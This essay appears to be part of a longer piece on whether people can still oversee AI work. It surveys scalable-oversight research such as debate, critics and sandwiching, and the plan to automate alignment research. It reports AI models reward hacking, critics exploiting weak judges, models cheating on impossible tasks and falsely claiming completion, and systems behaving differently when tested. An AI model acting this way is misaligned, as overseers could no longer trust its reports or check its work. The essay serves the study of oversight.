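People still take part in most AI-assisted programming, at least at some companies. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). In Anthropic's 2025 survey, more than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. So most changes at these companies still gave somebody a reason to think about the code. But "steer" could mean anything from designing a change to typing one line of instructions, and only designing the change would give a reviewer much practice.

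As AI improves, firms will have less reason to pay for that practice. Gan and Gan show why with a mathematical model of an organisation that checks work using both people and an automated checker. With the weakest checker in their example, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors and keeps its people skilled enough to catch 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the best checker, it catches 99.3% of errors but gives up routine practice, and its people catch only 21.5% when the checker first fails. The managers in the model foresee this loss of skill and accept it because practice costs money and adds little while the checker works. The percentages depend on values that Gan and Gan chose, so they illustrate the danger without predicting its size.

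Some industries require staff to stay in practice rather than leaving the choice to managers. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep their licences active, and they also take a yearly operating test. Some Anthropic engineers practise voluntarily, occasionally solving a problem by hand that they know Claude could solve.

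Counting hours of practice does not show whether people can still find faults, so Gan and Gan recommend testing that directly. A software firm could plant known errors in a sample of code changes, switch off the AI and count how many errors its reviewers catch. It would need to repeat the test regularly and include people who joined after AI began writing most of the code.

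## Can weaker judges check the work of stronger AI systems?

Most programmers who review AI-written code could have written it themselves, given enough time. People also want to use AI for work they never had the skill to do. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people could not do or check unaided. The judge in these methods may be a person or a weaker AI system that people already trust.

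A poor judge does more harm here than a poor buyer does with a single order, because developers often train an AI system by rewarding the answers a judge rates highly. A judge who accepts bad answers teaches the system to produce more of them. The system may learn to produce whatever the judge likes, much as suppliers shift effort to the qualities a buyer can see.

The field began by assuming that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike and colleagues relied on this assumption in 2018 when they proposed recursive reward modelling. They expected people to need help with evaluation as tasks became harder, and proposed using AI to provide it. In 2022, Leike defended the assumption as a very general principle.

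### How AI could help its own judge

Recursive reward modelling starts with a task that people can judge. They rate a system's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict the ratings, then use its predictions as feedback to train the system. Once the system is good at the task, it helps people judge a harder one. Developers use the new ratings to train a new reward model, and the cycle repeats.

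If people can tell whether a few lines of code do what they should, AI systems trained on those judgements could check a long program piece by piece, and a person could judge the whole program from their reports. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that such methods assume one person can judge each piece correctly, although experts may disagree about some pieces. Breaking up a task also helps only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. It would be a poor way to judge a car that fails because of how its parts interact.

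Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, also in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question and attack each other's arguments over several turns. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. If one system calls a program safe and the other names an input that makes it crash, the judge only has to run the program on that input. The method works only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

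To test a method, researchers need a task for which somebody knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested "sandwiching", which uses a model that is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. Non-experts do the task with the model's help, and researchers score their answers against the experts'. If the non-experts come close, the same method might work on tasks that no expert can do.

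### The early experiments

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues had models write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise. Critics sometimes invented problems, so a judge with an AI critic still has to decide which complaints are real.

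Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran a sandwiching test in the same year. People who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. But a later analysis of the data found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People may have done well simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest, which works only while they know things the model does not.

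Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about a text that the debaters could see but the judges could not. For comparison, other judges heard from a single "consultant", who had to argue for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Judges did better with debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that when the consultants were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

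Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI models as judges and included mathematics, coding and logic problems in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate had a smaller advantage on these problems. Some of its earlier success may have come from debaters quoting a text the judge had not read, which is useful but does not require much judgement. A buyer who lacks information in the same way would mainly need the supplier's test records.

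The consultant is also an odd baseline for debate, because few people would hire an adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In "open consultancy", the AI system argues for the answer it prefers. This is much closer to how people use AI, and it is harder for debate to outperform, because a judge who simply agrees with a good system will usually be right.

### Two experiments with an adviser who is usually right

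Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people could do better than that. They chose questions on which an AI system was right exactly 75% of the time, and told people the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

The first experiment had 192 participants from an online recruitment site. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer and a probability that it was right, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. They typically spent about seven minutes in total on each question. Before questioning the AI, half of the participants read two arguments it had written, one for each answer, in something like a one-round debate.

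People had more time and better tools in the second experiment. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on similar subjects, over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a first answer, read a detailed answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Another ten people, recruited separately, did the research without any help from AI.

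| Experiment | How people answered | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Alone | 55% |
| First | After questioning the AI | 69% |
| First | After reading both arguments and questioning the AI | 73% |
| First | *The AI alone* | 75% |
| Second | With the AI's answer and online research | 74% |
| Second | With the AI's answer, its research questions and online research | 73% |
| Second | With online research only | 73% |
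| Second | *The AI alone* | 75% |

Neither form of help significantly changed overall accuracy. In the first experiment, participants as a whole did significantly worse than the AI they were questioning, and they would have scored higher by accepting its first answer every time.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the AI's original answer was wrong, and 72 ended up with the right answer. But judging by the overall score, participants also got roughly 100 of the 576 other questions wrong, so doubting the AI lost them more correct answers than it gained. In 20 of the 72 successes, the AI had switched to the right answer. In another 40, participants had noticed the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a system that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

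Reading both arguments did help on the questions the AI got wrong. This is the most encouraging result for debate, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. People who had read both arguments were generally slower to accept the AI's view.

More worryingly, about 20 minutes of online research left the freelancers more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The AI explained its choice phrase by phrase. A reader could look up the opening words, find that they did mean "at the funeral, I", and feel reassured, even though both sentences began with those words. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims.

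Experts thought that only about 40% of the research questions on the AI's list were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave, people who received the list did slightly worse than those who did not (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in a second, smaller wave, when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each right answer. Even then, accuracy was about the same as the AI's.

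Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing a plausible answer helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones. Ten people are too few to show this, and they weren't randomly assigned to that group.

Recchia and colleagues tested simple kinds of help, using two-choice questions and AI models that are now old. But they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern model. This standard is demanding but fair, because a company that can get the same accuracy by trusting its AI gains nothing from paying people to check it.

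### Debate since 2025

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. Participants judged claims about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the claim, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

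Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single consultant made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When the researchers combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that people can then judge well. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people being right after the debate, which is not clearly better than the average of 46 expected from random guessing. The consultant also had to defend an assigned side, so the experiment does not meet Recchia and colleagues' challenge.

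Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues help explain why AI judges differ. They compared debate with open consultancy on programming problems and visual puzzles, using five pairs of stronger and weaker models. One model proposed an answer, and a critic that was free to agree with the answer gave its view to a weaker judge.

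The critic helped in three of the five pairs, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself and did much less checking.

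Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a buyer could use the same two conditions to decide whether a second opinion is worthwhile. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough. Using AI judges, Elasky and colleagues beat open consultancy on problems where a judge can test a counterexample. It is still unknown whether human judges can do the same on questions of law or medicine.

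These experiments measure a judge's accuracy at one moment, but a system in training has thousands of chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition mathematics using a weaker model's verdicts. They held back the correct answers to check the results. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

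The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic argued against each solution. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The critic also kept accuracy from collapsing after its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

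The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although they acknowledge that some faults take longer to explain. Using much smaller models, Wang (2026) found in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* that systems fooled better judges to a lesser degree, though the experiments could not separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of the gap in ability between judge and system.

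As of October 2026, there was no known documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Companies may be using some of these ideas privately.

### What happens as the gap grows

An oversight method that works with a slightly stronger system may fail with a much stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different ability play four games in which an overseer tries to detect an opponent's deception. Depending on the game, the overseer judged a debate, looked for a hidden fault in a program, tried to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis, or tried to identify the secret killer in the party game Mafia.

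They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400)),

so a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with the hidden fault and 9.4% in the simulated crisis. The rates fall further for stronger opponents.

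Debate did best because more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers. In practice, a judge facing a stronger system would also face harder questions.

The estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Whether stages help depends on the game. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the game favours neither side, a direct check across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. With one model halfway between, each of the two checks spans 200 points and succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only about 6% of the time.

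Now suppose the game favours the overseer by 400 points. The direct check succeeds 50% of the time. Each of the two smaller checks succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed about 58% of the time. Adding a stage helps here because checking already has an advantage, which scalable oversight assumed from the start. The calculation also assumes that the two checks are independent, but models that share blind spots could miss the same fault.

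### When experts hold the answer key

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the AI, which is no longer a safe assumption in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for under $3 each on average.

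Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Once the specialists had corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right. The specialists knew the work as well as any buyer could hope to, yet if developers had used their original solutions to train a model, they would have penalised it for correct answers.

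The specialists could still recognise their errors once someone gave them a reason to look. An expert can therefore use disagreement with a capable AI system to decide what to recheck. This does not help when both make the same mistake.

The physicists also had an easier task than many judges because they could compare one number with another. Such a comparison reveals little about the method behind an answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes science problem solutions that contain no false steps but use a shortcut to avoid the analysis the problem was meant to test. AI judges tended to miss these shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves.

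Experts still had a clear advantage in a study of open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for computing. The agents did all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up their results.

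An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version and rejected it, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal existed. These reviewers had spent months on the same question, so they knew what a serious attempt would involve. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but the sample was only two questions.

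AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections before the experts saw the papers. They listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. One of the AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. This doesn't show that it had good judgement because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

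Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of those accepted by the first. The researchers who wrote the original papers probably judged more carefully than a typical committee, but few pieces of work can be reviewed by someone who has just spent months on the same question.

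One response to the shortage of experts is to teach their standards to an AI judge. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, tried this for rating the sources AI systems cite when answering questions about the news. Senior experts helped write detailed standards, and other experts applied them to a set of examples. The researchers then built an AI judge to follow the standards, and asked two AI coding agents to devise their own ways of rating sources without the standards.

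They measured how well each judge agreed with the experts about which sources were bad, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge with the experts' standards scored 0.79, while the two agents without them scored 0.30 and 0.03.

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model cannot work out expert standards by itself. Their test does not quite show that, because the experts had made particular choices about what counts as a bad source, such as including all commercial content. An agent that had never seen this definition could have made sensible judgements and still scored badly. The researchers also work at or with Forum AI, a company that builds judges of this kind.

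The result makes more sense as evidence about the effect of written standards. The AI judge improved greatly once experts had stated what they wanted, which required them to know the field well. Even then, its ratings of whole answers correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.37. Moving to another field, such as medicine or finance, would require new experts and new standards.

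## Does experience with suppliers carry over to AI?

Some AI researchers want AI to do much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Faults in this work could do more harm than a failed brake. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike proposed that people build a system just good enough at the research to help them align more capable systems, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. They would spend their own time mainly on evaluating its work.

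Speed is one reason for the plan. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that AI will take over the research that makes AI more capable while safety still depends on human researchers, who are few and slow and might not finish in time.

### A client who does not know what to ask for

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extends his argument about chairs and refrigerators to alignment. He expects attempts to outsource alignment research to AI to fail more often than not, because the clients don't understand what they want from the research or which features of it deserve attention. He argues that the work will be bad in ways they don't notice, and that a more capable AI system would not remove this bottleneck. He still sees a significant chance that people will manage to outsource most alignment work.

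People routinely outsource skilled thinking. No chief executive could do all the engineering in a phone or an airliner, yet these products work. Leike points out in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that companies spend far less effort evaluating employees than the employees spend working. If the evaluations were worthless, promotions and dismissals would be random, and companies that skipped them would do better. This is good evidence that evaluation provides some information even when it takes much less effort than the work, but it does not show that such evaluation catches rare and serious faults.

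Many of the successes also involve standard products, or products that fail visibly. A small business that orders custom software can see that the result is slow and full of bugs, but it cannot tell in advance which programmer would do better, and it may not be able to afford several attempts. Leike's own example of a market that works badly is nutritional supplements. Buyers would need a laboratory to check them, and many contain less of the active ingredient than is listed on the label. Alignment research is more like custom software and supplements than phones. But its buyers would be AI researchers, who know much more about the product than someone choosing vitamins.

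Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, even a human researcher who found a solution could not convince the others. In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one person answered that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. Another pointed out that people's proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them for looking safe when they are not.

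A third commenter illustrated this selection problem with invented numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A search that selects only for looking promising would then find a working proposal about once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries. A critic objected that the same calculation would imply that human researchers almost never produce good work, when they sometimes do. The reply was that researchers can examine their own reasoning as well as the result, and can sometimes show that reasoning to others.

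Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating work by examining it directly and by examining the process that produced it. A manager's review may catch an employee's innocent bugs but miss any that the employee hides on purpose. Such a review is good enough if the manager has reason to believe the employee is honest. Researchers usually have evidence that their colleagues are honest, but Carlsmith thinks it may be harder to get such evidence about AI. If so, researchers would have to examine an AI system's work more closely than they examine each other's.

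### Which research can people evaluate?

The answer may depend on the kind of research. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model gives dishonest answers in a test. In what he calls normal science, which includes biology, physics and mathematics, experts judge work by experiments or formal reasoning and have a good record of reaching agreement. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, can't be checked by experiment or formal reasoning when someone has to judge it. People can only think and argue about it, and they often continue to disagree.

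Carlsmith thinks a large part of alignment research resembles normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating that part. He is more worried about the conceptual part, which includes working out what could go wrong with systems that do not exist yet. He hopes AI systems can run a huge number of experiments on evaluation methods, which would help people judge the conceptual work.

AI can already do well on tasks where results can be scored. In 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, without making the model less capable. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers. But Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that most alignment research is less clear-cut and takes research taste to evaluate.

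His earlier case for optimism relied partly on the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees agreed on 77% of their decisions, even though writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12. But the committees agreed on only about half of the acceptances, which implies that each accepted about 23% of the papers. Two committees accepting 23% at random would agree 65% of the time, because both would reject most papers. The reviewers did better than chance, but not by much, and they could also have agreed on a mistake.

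Real-world feedback would correct some mistakes, but in alignment it can be dangerous to obtain. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. The most direct way to learn whether a system will behave well in the world is to release it. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* notes that companies can ultimately check work on making AI more capable against revenue and try again when it fails, while alignment depends on human judgement, which may be wrong.

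### Mistakes without deception

In May 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute published the most detailed argument against relying on this plan, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider a company that uses each generation of AI to study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not "scheming", or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the company starts using the new system, including to help assess its successor.

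The researchers argue that even if the AI systems doing the work are not scheming, the company could still end up confident and wrong.

A task is crisp if it has clear criteria for success and fuzzy if it does not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they cannot define exactly what a bus looks like. The worrying ones are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", for which human judgement is also systematically flawed. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. More reviewers would not have helped, because they would have believed in it too.

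Some important tasks in alignment research are of this kind. A company cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so it tests something else, such as whether the system tells the truth in an experiment. Somebody then has to decide how much the experiment reveals about the system's behaviour elsewhere.

Human researchers make mistakes in such judgements too, but the institute's researchers expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to catch, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

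AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers do not think to look for them. For example, an AI system doing research might write a test for scheming and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would let the model under test work out that it was being tested. A reviewer could easily fix this mistake, but models can also infer things such as who wrote a text from much subtler clues that a person would never check.

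Copies of the same model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes more often than different people do. They also produce research faster than anyone can read it carefully. Eventually, their arguments may rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

The behavior of current models gives some support to these worries. The paper cites developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. These faults are relatively easy to catch because the researchers knew the tasks were impossible. The claim that less visible faults will become common is a prediction that is inherently hard to test.

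### How ten correct papers can mislead

An assessment that combines many pieces of research may be wrong even if each piece is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Suppose a company starts out thinking that a new system is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become

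2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1,

which is a probability of scheming of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing, and that reading them does not change this 10%. The probability of scheming is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

about fifty times higher. Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave it at 5%.

No paper in this example contains an error, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing to object to. Two human reviewers can also share blind spots, but a company can at least ask where they trained. AI research may rest on a shared assumption that nobody has recognised as one.

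The institute's researchers see two ways to get AI systems to do such tasks reliably. Developers could train them on similar tasks that are easier to judge and hope the skill carries over, or they could improve the judging through scalable oversight. The researchers think neither is ready. Nobody can directly measure whether the skill has carried over to a task nobody can judge. Oversight methods such as debate break a question into parts but do not yet have a good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

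### Replies to the institute's paper

In an online discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter thought the paper overestimated how confident people would become. People would notice some bad AI work, conclude that there was more, and trust all of it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then change minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. The main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence.

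This is plausible, but it matters how people discount the work. In the example above, a cautious reader could multiply the odds by 1.41 for each paper instead of by 2. Ten papers would give a 3% probability of scheming, fairly close to the right answer. But twenty papers would bring it back down to 0.1%, and AI can write twenty almost as easily as ten. Readers would have to limit how much any number of papers could convince them in total. People may not discount enough, because the freelancers who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident even when the answers were wrong. Those freelancers were not experts, though.

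A commenter who tests physical AI systems for a living argued that part of the problem is easier than the paper suggests. Engineers can list the situations in which a system must behave well, measure how many of them their tests have covered, and keep looking for situations missing from the list. This replaces one big judgement with many smaller ones. The commenter conceded that the method does not help engineers combine related evidence or decide whether a test is relevant to alignment. It also works poorly if a system behaves differently when someone is measuring it.

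Another commenter thought that framing a problem badly was a more basic danger than adding up evidence badly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts estimated how likely many borrowers were to default together, using data from years in which house prices had only risen. Each model was reasonable given its assumptions. Adding up the evidence better would probably not have helped, because the flaw was in the choice of data, and nobody doing the work had a reason to question it. If this is right, a company needs people who can check its AI researchers' results and people who can question how those researchers have framed a problem.

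### What suppliers have that AI systems lack

The carmakers' experience may be too encouraging a guide to AI, because suppliers have reasons to do good work that don't depend on the buyer's judgement. A supplier of bad half shafts may owe compensation and lose its next order to a rival. A model has no money and loses nothing when a customer leaves. Its developer can lose money and customers, but in alignment research the developer is often the customer, since AI companies use their own models to study safety. Compensation would also help little after a catastrophe.

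An inspector who once designed brakes has probably made many of the same mistakes as a supplier's engineers, or seen colleagues make them, and knows where to look for them. This knowledge is part of the judgement that firms lose when they stop designing, and less of it may apply to an AI system that fails in unfamiliar ways.

Buyers and suppliers also hire from the same labour market. Fiat could recover some of its design skills because other people still had them. If AI did most alignment research everywhere, there might be few people with the necessary skills left to hire. Carlsmith points out that the field is young and has few experts even now. A company could ask a second AI system for advice, but it would have to judge that advice too.

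### What a buyer can do with a model but not with a supplier

In other ways, AI is much easier to examine than a supplier. A supplier's engineers charge for their time, lose patience and remember their earlier answers. A researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times in slightly different words, in a new conversation each time, and compare the answers. This exposes guesses and contradictions, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

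A company that tests a fixed version of an AI model can use exactly that version for the work, whereas a consulting firm might hand the job to someone more junior than the consultants the company assessed.

More importantly, people can test a model on questions whose answers they know, as in sandwiching. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists who do not know string theory would then try to reproduce the results with the model's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. A carmaker could give a supplier a similar test, but it could hardly pay for hundreds of designs it did not need.

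These tests are the best reason to think AI may be easier to supervise than suppliers. However, they depend on the unknown questions resembling the known ones. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better, as a supplier may during an inspection.

A buyer can also ask a model to criticise its own work, which few suppliers would do frankly. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike reports that Saunders and colleagues tested model critiques of summaries, which helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. The team also found surprisingly few flaws that a model could detect in its own answers but did not point out when asked, though larger models were no better. This is encouraging about a model's frankness, but the test did not cover flaws that the model cannot detect.

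Finally, a buyer can give the same problem to several companies' models at little extra cost. If their answers differ, somebody should look more closely. The models can also agree on a wrong answer, since they may have learned from much of the same text.

### Which lessons carry over

With AI, too, a firm will probably lose the ability to specify work before it loses the ability to inspect it. Fiat's engineers could still tell that a finished car had missed its targets when they could no longer say clearly what they wanted from a dashboard. In alignment, the equivalent of writing a specification is deciding what evidence would show that a system is safe. To show how much work this can take, a commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* suggested that designing AES, a widely trusted encryption method, may have taken only about a tenth as much effort as learning what makes encryption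 secure, including which attacks to worry about. Another participant replied that recognising a good method is still easier than inventing one. Both can be right, because recognising a good method is easy only after somebody has learned what makes a method good.

Expertise elsewhere in an organisation may also fail to reach the people who judge the work, as it did at Fiat. The institute's researchers expect that, as automation advances, people will come to act like a funding body, setting broad directions, allocating resources and reviewing the results. A company could employ someone who knows why a certain honesty test is misleading, but that person might never see the safety assessment that relies on it. To find such gaps, the company would have to check who had examined each important assumption and whether they had done that kind of research themselves, rather than just count the experts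 it employs.

However, Fiat's experience of correcting faults late is a poor guide to AI. Its cars eventually mostly met their targets because engineers could build one, measure it and send parts back. Nobody can do that safely with a system that might cause a catastrophe the first time it fails. Leike thinks this danger is smaller than people once feared. He told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that developers can improve their safeguards step by step with each model. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he lists earlier models that lied or cheated on tests, but judges that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Developers have survived many failures and learned from them, but in 2022 Leike himself warned that success with systems less capable than people might not continue with more capable ones. Those systems might become better at passing tests than developers are at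 designing them, which carmakers don't have to worry about with brakes.

An AI company also cannot count on having as long as Fiat had to relearn what it has lost. During Fiat's five-year recovery, suppliers went on making much the same kinds of parts. An AI company may replace its models several times in five years, so its researchers would be trying to catch up with work that was still changing.

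Some of the carmakers' difficulties need not carry over either. Carmakers had to judge suppliers from a few projects, each lasting years, and could rarely repeat one with only one thing changed. A company using AI can repeat a task that way in an afternoon, if the task has a known answer. For instance, it could give the same flawed safety assessment to reviewers who have done alignment research and to reviewers who have only supervised it, and count how many in each group find the flaw.
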